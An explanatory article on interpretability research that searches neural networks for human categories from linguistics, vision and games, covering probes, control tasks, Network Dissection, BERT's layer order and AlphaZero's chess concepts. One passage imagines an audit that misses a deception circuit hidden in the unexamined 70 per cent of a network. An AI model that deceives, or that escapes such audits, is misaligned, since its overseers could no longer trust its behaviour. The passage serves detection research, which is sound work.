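# Searching neural networks for concepts from linguistics, vision and games, and what the search can miss

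## What it means to search a network for known categories

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by working through examples and adjusting them to reduce the network's errors. The trained network may label photographs, continue sentences or play chess well, but training produces no explanation of what the numbers do. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do.

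A common way to study a neural network is to search it for categories that people already use in another field, such as nouns and verbs in linguistics, edges and objects in vision, or threats in chess. The researcher picks a category, looks for something inside the network that correlates with it, and, if they find it, concludes that the network represents the category. Researchers disagree about how much such a finding establishes and how much of the network it leaves unexplained.

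### Layers, activations and features

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a basic design that still serves as an introduction. Simple units (also known as neurons) sit in layers, with the input at the bottom, the output at the top and one or more hidden layers in between. If y_i is the output of unit i, and w_ji is the strength, or weight, of the connection from unit i to unit j, then unit j receives the total

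x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i

and passes on

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)),

which squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training compares the network's output with the desired output, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The task fixes what the input and output units stand for. It leaves open what the hidden units stand for, and that is why anyone has to go and look.

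Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, here the y values. Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Newer networks, including the transformers behind current chatbots, have other squeezing functions and more elaborate wiring, but "weights" and "activations" mean the same thing in them. We can picture the activations of a layer with 500 units as a point in a space of 500 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed way of combining the units' activations, and it can track something that no single unit tracks.

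A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. It is hard to define when a network "represents" something. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions. Some part of the model must become active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating that part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it used to get right. Freiesleben finds very weak evidence that single units meet both conditions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, report that individual neurons often respond to several concepts that a human would consider unrelated, which is one reason researchers now tend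 to look for directions in activation space instead.

### Where the categories come from

A domain ontology is the set of categories and relations that a field uses to describe its subject. Most of the examples that follow use the ontologies of linguistics, vision and games.

- Linguistics has parts of speech (noun, verb), parse trees (which words group into which phrases), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions pick out the same person or thing). It also has relations, such as being the subject of a verb.
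- Classical vision science has edges, textures, parts such as a wheel or an ear, and whole objects.
- Games have piece value (a chess queen is worth about nine pawns), threats, look-ahead (working through moves and replies before choosing), the value of a position (how well it should turn out for a player) and best response (the choice that does best against what the opponent does).

The usual argument for expecting human concepts inside a network, as Freiesleben reconstructs it, is that people rely on concepts when they classify pictures or write text, and networks now do the same tasks, so networks must have developed the same concepts. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes the standard account for vision, in which a network that classifies animals detects colours and textures in its first layers, then eyes, ears and fur, and finally the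 animals themselves.

A network that does the same task as people doesn't necessarily use the same concepts. For example, it can learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and so label many pictures correctly without any concept of a wolf. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts along with some that no human uses. If so, a search for human categories should find some of them, but that won't show that the network has no other concepts.

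### Template search in five steps

Template search means looking inside a network for categories fixed in advance from a domain ontology. Done in full, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a category, say "noun".
2. Collect labelled inputs. Here these are sentences in which someone has marked the part of speech of every word. The researcher runs them through the network and records the activations at some layer.
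3. Fit a readout of the activations. The usual readout is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled category from a network's activations. In its simplest form it computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. The network itself does not change.
4. Compare the result with a baseline. One baseline is a control task, a probing task with arbitrary labels, which measures how much a probe can learn by itself. The accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the arbitrary ones is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95 per cent on nouns and 93 per cent on random labels has told the researcher very little about nouns.
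5. Intervene. An intervention changes activations on purpose to see whether the network's output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If the probe found a direction w, the researcher can subtract from h whatever part of it lies along w, leaving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and check whether the network now handles nouns worse.

The fourth and fifth steps test different things. A probe with high selectivity shows that information about nouns is available at that layer, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that goes unused later. The intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Damage to the output is evidence that the network was using the direction, but an unchanged output may only mean that the same information also travels by another route.

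The same procedure works on images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the user define a concept such as "striped" by supplying examples. A linear classifier separates the activations for striped images from those for random images, and the direction perpendicular to the dividing surface represents stripes. The method then calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This resembles the fifth step, but it measures the effect of a very small change in the activations without removing anything.

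### Hinton's family trees

The idea of naming what hidden units do is older than these tools. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same shape. Twelve relationships (father, aunt, nephew and so on) connect the people, giving 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt ...". Given a person and a relationship, the network must turn on the output unit for whoever completes the fact. Colin has two aunts, so for "Colin has aunt ..." it must turn on two units.

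Each person and each relationship has a separate input unit, so the input contains no information about whether Colin is English, young or male. The 24 person units feed one group of six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a last hidden layer of six that leads to the output. The network has to represent 24 people with only six units, and Hinton wanted to know what those six would encode.

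Hinton found this out by reading the weights. For each of the six units, he drew the 24 connections from the individual people, using colour to show each weight's sign and area to show its size. Unit 1's weights separate the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracks generation and is moderately active for the middle one, although nothing in training labelled people by generation or specified that there were three. Unit 6 tracks which branch of the family a person belongs to. Hinton had also made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large.

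None of the six units for the first person encodes that person's sex. A list of kinship categories to look for in this network would surely have included sex, and Hinton admits he was somewhat surprised at first. His explanation is that each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the first person's sex is redundant. One of the six relationship units does encode the sex of the answer, which brings the number of named hidden units to four out of thirty.

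Compared with the five steps, this search was informal. Hinton chose the names after seeing the weights, judged the fit by eye, and reported neither a baseline nor an intervention on the named units. The missing baseline matters because a probe can succeed by memorising labels. A linear probe on the 24 *input* units, fitted on all 24 people, would identify nationality perfectly, but it would do equally well on any arbitrary division of the people into two groups, because each person has a separate unit. The finding about unit 1 is interesting because six units leave much less room for memorisation.

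His supporting evidence was that the network generalised. He trained it twice on 100 of the 104 facts, from different random starting weights, and tested it on the other four. One run got all four right and the other got three. He took this to show that the structure the network had extracted agrees with the structure people see in the domain. Eight answers are a small sample, but guessing among 24 people would almost never get seven of them right, so the network had evidently learned regularities of kinship. Only an intervention could show whether unit 2 in particular does what its name suggests.

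### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan described it in a 1964 book on method in the behavioural sciences. He called it "the principle of the drunkard's search", after a joke about a drunkard who looks for his house key under a lamp, some way from where he dropped it, because the light is better there. Kaplan thought this habit spoiled much of the effort in those sciences. He also described a related problem, the law of the instrument, in which a small boy given a hammer finds that everything he meets needs pounding.

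The streetlight joke has some experimental support. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* describes a laboratory study in which participants who learned the value of an attractive but second-rate project earned less and made fewer breakthrough discoveries. More of them relied on what others found, and fewer produced new data. The study is about groups of explorers, not neural networks, but a published catalogue of noun detectors and edge detectors could plausibly have a similar effect on the next researcher.

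The streetlight risk in template search is that researchers will find only what their chosen categories can show and mistake it for the whole computation. This description is too vague to test because it combines three claims that could be true or false independently.

An apparent match between a network's response and a known category may be false. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in BERT, a language model, that seemed to respond to one consistent pattern, but the pattern did not hold when the researchers ran the same model on a different dataset. A probe can also mislead by picking up something correlated with the category, such as how common a word is, which is correlated with its part of speech. Even a consistent response can be mislabelled. Räz observes that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.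 Control tasks, new datasets and images that have the bars but no plane can directly test whether a response matches the category.

A match may also be correct but leave other computation hidden. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to detect whether a row of on-off values is a mirror image of itself. Both hidden units stay off for a symmetrical row and one comes on for any other row, so a search for "symmetry" in the hidden layer would succeed completely but miss how the network detects it. The weights on each side of the midpoint have sizes in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows its own total. Weights at mirrored positions have opposite signs, so the two totals cancel only when the halves mirror each other. No list of visual categories includes this method, so a search using such a list would not find it. For larger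 networks, the relevant quantity is coverage, the share of a network's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which describes neurons by combining labelled concepts, states that neuron-level explanations cannot by themselves identify everything a representation encodes.

A search that finds nothing may give false reassurance. Where the method draws on an annotated dataset, a feature missing from the annotations cannot appear in any explanation, as *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* acknowledges. Räz connects this to the "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that picking the best hypothesis from a limited set gives no assurance that the true one was in the set. Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk in the field. They imagine a team that reports finding no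 deception circuit (a set of connected parts that produces deceptive behaviour) after analysing 30 per cent of the computation, when the circuit is in the other 70 per cent. They advise stating exactly which portion the search examined. A more direct test is to run the search on a network known to contain what it is looking for, and count how often the search finds it.

Separating the claims matters because the remedies differ. Better baselines would greatly reduce false matches, but they would not help find a category that was never on the list.

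### The case for templates

Searching a network without starting from known categories is hard because there are so many ways to divide the inputs. Hinton suggested thinking of each unit as a way of dividing the inputs into two groups, so that the search for a good representation is a search through possible sets of divisions. There are 8,388,607 ways to divide his 24 people into two groups, and each additional person roughly doubles the number. Kinship vocabulary narrows this to a handful worth trying first, and three of the obvious ones turned out to be in the network. Hinton made a comparison with chemistry, where finding laws is much easier for a scientist who already has the terms "acid", "salt" and "base" than for one who must discover the terms as well.

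Testing a template also takes little computation, because a linear probe is one small classifier fitted to stored activations. And since the category and its labels exist before anyone looks, the hypothesis can fail. It is harder to test a name that someone invents after inspecting the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes in roughly this way, to generate hypotheses that interventions then test.

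*In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a blog post by 4gravitons with examples from physics, offers a more general defence. Scientists face spaces much too large to search at random, so they need new tools, and it makes sense to build those tools where they can see what they are doing, as one would build night-vision goggles under a lamp. Probes and interventions fit this argument fairly well, since researchers can check them on nouns and edges, where they already know what a right answer looks like. The defence assumes that someone eventually uses the tools to search for unfamiliar categories. A probe can't do this alone, because it needs labels. Sparse autoencoders don't need category labels, which is a large part of their appeal. These models are trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set.

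## What searches with labelled categories have found

A probe needs labels, and linguistics, vision and chess had many of them before anyone applied them to neural networks. Linguists had annotated sentences by hand, vision researchers had outlined objects in photographs, and chess programmers had written code that scores a position for threats or king safety. Barez and colleagues say this kind of work on language peaked between 2016 and 2019. The best-known studies therefore examined networks that are now old, and almost all of their evidence is correlational, without interventions to test it.

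### The order of grammatical tasks in BERT

Traditional language software worked as a pipeline. It tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, found names, identified semantic roles and finally resolved coreference, with each stage building on the earlier ones. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same order in BERT's layers. BERT had been trained without grammatical labels, on 3.3 billion words of English, to fill in hidden words and predict whether one sentence follows another.

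Tenney and colleagues used a method called edge probing, which puts different grammatical tasks into one format. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and must predict a label. In "The dog chased cats", it might receive the activations for "chased" and "cats" and have to predict that the cats are the thing acted on. It receives no activations for the other words, so if its prediction is correct, the activations for those two words must contain something about their place in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues used eight such tasks and kept BERT's weights fixed, so training the probe could not change BERT.

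To find out where the information sits, they let the probe read a weighted blend of all the layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i,ℓ

Here h_i,ℓ is the list of activations for word i at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training fits the weights along with the probe. The centre of gravity is then the average layer, weighted by how much the probe relies on it:

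centre of gravity = Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ

If a probe puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 10, its centre of gravity is 7, a layer it doesn't use at all. The centre of gravity is an average, so it can't be relied on to identify a layer the probe uses.

The other measure, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. One probe sees only layer 0 (the representation of each word before BERT has taken any context into account), the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top layer, L. Write Δ_ℓ for the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available. Then

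expected layer = (Σ_ℓ ℓ Δ_ℓ) / (Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ), for ℓ from 1 to L.

Suppose the score is 80 with layer 0 alone, then rises to 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

On both measures, the tasks followed the traditional order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies (which word attaches to which), semantic roles, coreference. The order was roughly the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Some tasks fitted this order less well. Many names could be classified at layer 1, but classification of the harder ones kept improving until far up the network. For two of the more semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform across layers, so these tasks could hardly be assigned to particular layers.

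The two measures also point to different layers. In the 24-layer model, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the blending weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Such examples are common. Across the annotated collection from which they later chose sentences to examine, 89 per cent of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. The expected layer ignores whatever layer 0 gets right, so its value for parts of speech describes at most the remaining 11 per cent or so of the words.

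The order is also an average over many sentences, and individual ones can depart from it. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes initially label "toronto" as a place. According to the layer numbers on Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, the label changes from place to organisation, meaning the sports team, over layers 3 to 7, but the semantic role (Toronto is what got "smoked") is settled by layer 2 or 3, even though it is normally the later stage.

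The paper's other main example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", seems a weaker case of broken order, because the labels for "today" are revised in the traditional sequence. The word changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5, and towards being the doer of the action from layers 6 to 9.

It is unclear how often BERT departs from the pipeline order. An early abstract of *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) calls inversions occasional, while the final paper calls them frequent. Neither gives a count, and the sentences examined came from a filter that selects ambiguous ones. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) later reopened the question of whether BERT has such a pipeline.

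### Sentence trees as distances

A part of speech belongs to a single word, but a parse tree connects all the words in a sentence. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, from 2019, looks for the whole tree at once. It tests whether words that are close together in the tree are also close together in activation space, after a suitable transformation. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) defines the distance between two words in the tree as the number of steps between them. The probe is a single matrix B, and *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) gives its distance as

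d_B(h_i, h_j) = ‖B h_i − B h_j‖²

Take "The dog chased cats" again. In its tree, "the" attaches to "dog", while "dog" and "cats" both attach to "chased". Imagine a network with only four activations per word: (1, 1, 0, 9) for "the", (1, 0, 0, 2) for "dog", (0, 0, 0, 5) for "chased" and (0, 0, 1, 3) for "cats". The fourth number tracks something unrelated to grammar. The raw squared distance between "dog" and "chased" is 1 + 9 = 10, which is useless. A matrix B that keeps the first three numbers and drops the fourth recovers the tree exactly:

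| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| dog, chased | 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| the, chased | 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| dog, cats | 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| the, cats | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The squaring matters when, for example, three words attach to the same verb. Each word should be 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two words. With ordinary distances, each pair would have to sit on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances allow this arrangement if each word lies in its own perpendicular direction from the verb.

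Training adjusts B to minimize the gap between the two kinds of distance across a corpus of parsed sentences. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains that a standard algorithm then joins the words of a new sentence using the shortest links available. In the example, it would pick the three pairs at distance 1, which are the three links of the tree.

"Dog" and "cats" are both one step from "chased", so the distances don't distinguish the subject from the object. They also don't identify the head, the word to which another attaches. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) describes the separate probe that Hewitt and Manning used to identify heads, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector stands for its depth in the tree. A later extension, the polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*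 (2024), adds the type and direction of each relation.

### Newer language models

Large language models also appear to process syntax before semantics, though the evidence for a more detailed order is weaker. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on the broad pattern and reports that its own geometric measurements partially confirm it.

*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to repeating the BERT study. It uses probes for parts of speech, names, dependencies and semantic roles in several Llama and Qwen1.5 models, and estimates the layers at which one level of information gives way to the next. These estimates are very uncertain. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the intervals for two successive transitions run from layer 2 to 24 and from layer 9 to 30. For Llama-3-70B, each interval covers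 about three quarters of the network. The paper attributes the width to gradual transitions rather than a failure of method, and it found a sharp transition in Qwen1.5-14B. But we would also expect very wide intervals if there were no boundary to find. Existing language software produced the labels, so the probes were learning to reproduce that software's analysis, including its mistakes.

The idea that the middle of a network is the most readable part has better support. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran over 54,000 probing evaluations on large language models, including the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. Intermediate layers beat the final one in every model, and a layer about 60 per cent of the way up was a good default. The tasks came from a general benchmark for text representations, so the result is weak evidence about grammar in particular.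 *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) found a similar peak in BERT's late-middle layers for a narrower category, the "noun to noun" construction in phrases like "day to day".

Researchers still use the structural probe. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to large models alongside the polar probe, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines it with the expected-layer formula to trace how a tree builds up. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits a probe at each layer and scores 42 grammatical relations separately. Separate scores are more informative than a single score for the whole tree, because a good average could hide a relation that the probe almost never recovers.

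### Visual concepts in single units

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, apply each unit at every position in a picture, which produces a map of where the unit was active. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated this map as a possible outline of some object or pattern and measured how accurate it was.

Network Dissection merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, as its source of correct labels. Broden has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, while those for scenes and textures apply to whole images.

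For each unit k, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset. Let M_k(x) be the region of image x where the unit exceeds that level, and L_c(x) the region labelled with concept c. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both summed over the images:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

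A unit counts as a detector for concept c if its score for c is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit gets the label of the one with the highest score.

This threshold is low. Suppose a unit's active regions total 1,000 pixels, the pixels labelled "dog" total 2,000, and 120 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 2,880 pixels and the score is about 0.042, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 88 per cent of its active region lies outside any dog. But a strict threshold would put common concepts at a disadvantage. A unit that is active at 0.5 per cent of positions can score at most 0.1 on a concept covering 5 per cent of them, even if all its activity falls within that concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable.

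The score for matching units to concepts is lenient, so it needs a good baseline. *Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations* (2017) built one from a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. It replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, and a network that undid the mixing would classify images just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. The matches therefore depended on the particular units that training had produced. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion.

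The results broadly fit the textbook account of vision networks. Colours and textures dominated the lower layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the last one. The training task also affected which detectors a network developed. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colours.

Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that matched a unit, but their text doesn't give the share of units that matched no concept. Their test with human raters allows a rough estimate of a similar share. Raters looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet and judged whether a phrase described them. Some phrases came from people in an earlier study and others from Network Dissection. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

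| Layer | Units | Raters accepted the human phrase | Of those, raters accepted the automatic label | Both, as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 256 | 49% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 384 | 64% | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% | 71% | 54% |

Even in the last layer, nearly half the units lacked a label that had passed both checks. Some of these units may still have had a suitable automatic label, since the paper reports the automatic labels' success rate only for units whose human phrase the raters had accepted. The gap in the lower layers is partly due to Broden, which had too few words for simple patterns. For one unit that a person described as responding to horizontal lines, Broden's nearest label was "crosswalk".

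The same problem affects another of their findings. Tripling the last layer to 768 units produced more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units didn't add a significant number of new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that further concepts don't help with recognising scenes. The additional units could instead have responded to things that Broden doesn't label.

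### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

BERT learned from human writing and the image networks learned from human photographs, so it may not be very surprising to find human categories in them. AlphaZero is a harder case because DeepMind trained this game-playing system by having it play against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a chess position and outputs an estimate of the result and a probability for each possible move. A separate search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed only the network.

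McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Many of their functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written separate routines for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for concepts such as forks, pins and pawn structure. Running these functions on positions from 100,000 recorded human games produced the labels, so nobody had to annotate positions by hand.

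Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations. With so many inputs, a probe could easily fit accidental patterns, so they used a linear probe with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For numerical concepts they scored it with

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers. They repeated all this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network over a million training steps, which produced a chart for each concept of where and when it becomes predictable.

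Many concepts became predictable at around 32,000 training steps. Stockfish's overall score for a position reached an r² above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards, in networks trained for 64,000 steps or more. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose throughout the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. A second training run gave very similar charts.

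The timing has some independent support. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought AlphaZero improved mainly at judging material between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, and mainly at king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. When McGrath and colleagues used chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, material became important at 16,000 steps and king safety from 32,000.

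Several concepts did badly:

- The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop had a low score even at its best layer, and a few concepts stayed close to zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures. McGrath and colleagues think the penalty may be responsible, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe with few non-zero weights can't follow them all.
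- Stockfish's general measure of threats scored relatively low, although specific threats, such as being able to capture the queen, scored high. The general measure combines which threats exist with how much each is worth, so AlphaZero may detect the same threats and value them differently.
- Threats, material and imbalance (another of Stockfish's measures of the pieces) peaked in early layers and then fell sharply. The network may use them for intermediate steps and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A search confined to the last layer would have missed them.

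McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore an imminent capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges through to the end. AlphaZero's search doesn't guarantee this, so its network would benefit from taking the capture into account. The errors therefore suggested how the human-designed score differs slightly from what the network computes.

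Games remain a popular setting for these searches. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the finding that linear probes can read the state of nearly every square of the board from Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) looks for a similar list of concepts chosen in advance, including threats, symmetry and the winner, in language models that learned a board game through reinforcement learning.

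### Beliefs and best responses

Game theory offers more general categories than chess does, such as a player's belief about the opponent, the best response to that belief, and a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy). Searches for these categories inside trained networks seem to be rare, and the ones discussed here are all recent.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides the most thorough example. In the study, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played simple two-action games, a form of poker and a hidden-identity word game. Just before the model chose its action, linear probes predicted quantities the model had no direct access to, such as the opponent's strategy or hidden card. The probes beat simple guessing baselines in all five tasks. In four, they were also more accurate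 than the model's own answers to the same questions posed in words.

A probe might do well here by computing the answer itself from facts in the prompt. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on those facts. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance for the Nash equilibrium, so the model's activations must contain the result of some calculation that is not in the prompt.

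The researchers call the decoded quantities "beliefs", meaning only the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract. They tested whether these quantities change as beliefs should. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80 per cent of the time and another type 40 per cent. Seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whatever they were before. The decoded beliefs followed this rule fairly well in early rounds. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its starting value.

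The researchers calculated the best response from the decoded belief rather than probing for it. For example, if action A earns 5 points against an opponent who also plays A and nothing otherwise, while B always earns 2, then a player who believes the opponent has a 70 per cent chance of playing A should choose A, for an expected 3.5 points. Acting on the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of the two-action games.

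Sobotka and colleagues found that probes could barely recover the opponent's type when identifying it meant working out equilibria from two payoff tables. Yet the larger models chose the best response most often in this condition. The researchers suggest that the models may have gone straight from the payoffs and past moves to an action, without representing the type. If so, good play doesn't always require the textbook categories. However, the conditions also differed in how much information the prompt contained, so the comparison isn't well controlled.

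Other work establishes less. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probes a transformer trained on poker for the rank of a hand and its equity (roughly, the share of the pot it can expect to win), and finds that a non-linear probe does better than a linear one. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reads the opponent's past action from every layer of Llama-3-8B, but the opponent had always made the same move within each history, so the two cases were easy to separate. The paper gives no score for the Nash action, because the model favoured that action on all 100 prompts and a probe can't learn a label that never varies. An earlier version had reported an apparent signal. *ElementaryNet* (2025) proves that part of a network for predicting human play could represent an approximate best response, but the proof uses weights chosen by hand and doesn't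 show that training produces them.

### What the ready-made categories saved

These searches saved work most obviously on labelling. Tenney and colleagues took their tasks from standard datasets, Bau and colleagues merged collections that others had annotated, and McGrath and colleagues used code that could label any chess position. Studying another layer or another stage of training required only more computing time.

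The categories also gave researchers predictions to test. The traditional pipeline specified an order before anyone had looked at BERT's layers, and the layers could easily have followed a different one. McGrath and colleagues also used a method with no concept list, which broke activations into recurring patterns and produced 720 of them across the 20 layers. Someone then had to examine and name each pattern, and most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

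A shared list of categories also lets researchers compare scores across networks. Bau and colleagues ranked four network designs by how many Broden concepts their units matched, with ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking measures how well a network fits the list, which may have little to do with how well it performs. When the researchers trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, it matched considerably fewer concepts, but its accuracy at recognising places was 50.5 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for the standard version.

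## When the search itself produces the match

A probe can score highly even when the network doesn't represent the category. The probe may have memorised the labels, recovered something already easy to read in the input, or learned to detect something that usually accompanies the category. Researchers have found examples of each, and each needs a different check.

### Control tasks

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe's high accuracy on a linguistic task shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task.

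In a control task for parts of speech, the researcher gives each word type (each distinct word) one random label, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label. "Dog" might always get label 7 and "chased" label 2. A probe can learn these labels because they are consistent, but they have no grammatical content, so it can learn them only by memorising the label for each word.

A probe can score highly on meaningless labels by memorising the label of each word. Suppose there are ten equally common labels, and 90 per cent of the words in the test sentences also appeared in training. A probe that memorised every training word's label would get those right and guess about a tenth of the rest correctly, for a score of 90 + 10/10 = 91 per cent.

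Selectivity corrects for this by subtracting accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real one. In an invented example, a small probe scores 94 per cent on parts of speech and 60 per cent on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96 and 90. Their selectivities are 34 and 6 points. The larger probe is more accurate but provides much weaker evidence, because it could have come close to the same score by memorising words. Memorising is a realistic worry for parts of speech because most words usually have the same tag wherever they appear, as the results at BERT's layer 0 showed.

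A probe with low selectivity leaves open whether the network has the category. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the probe's accuracy, but the probe could still be tracking something correlated with the category.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) describes a more basic objection to probing, which Pimentel and colleagues raised in 2020. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, so whatever BERT's activations reveal about a sentence's grammar was already in the words, and a powerful enough probe could have worked it out from them. If so, probes can't measure how much grammatical information BERT has created, only how easy that information is to extract, which is how Hewitt and Liang interpret probe accuracy. This is a more modest claim but still worth testing, and it explains why the size of the probe matters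 so much.

### Untrained networks

Another check is to run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. If the probe does about as well on this untrained network, training can't explain its success. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing studies from 2018 and 2019 recovered linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy. This is possible because random weights don't necessarily erase the information in the input. Different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with nouns.

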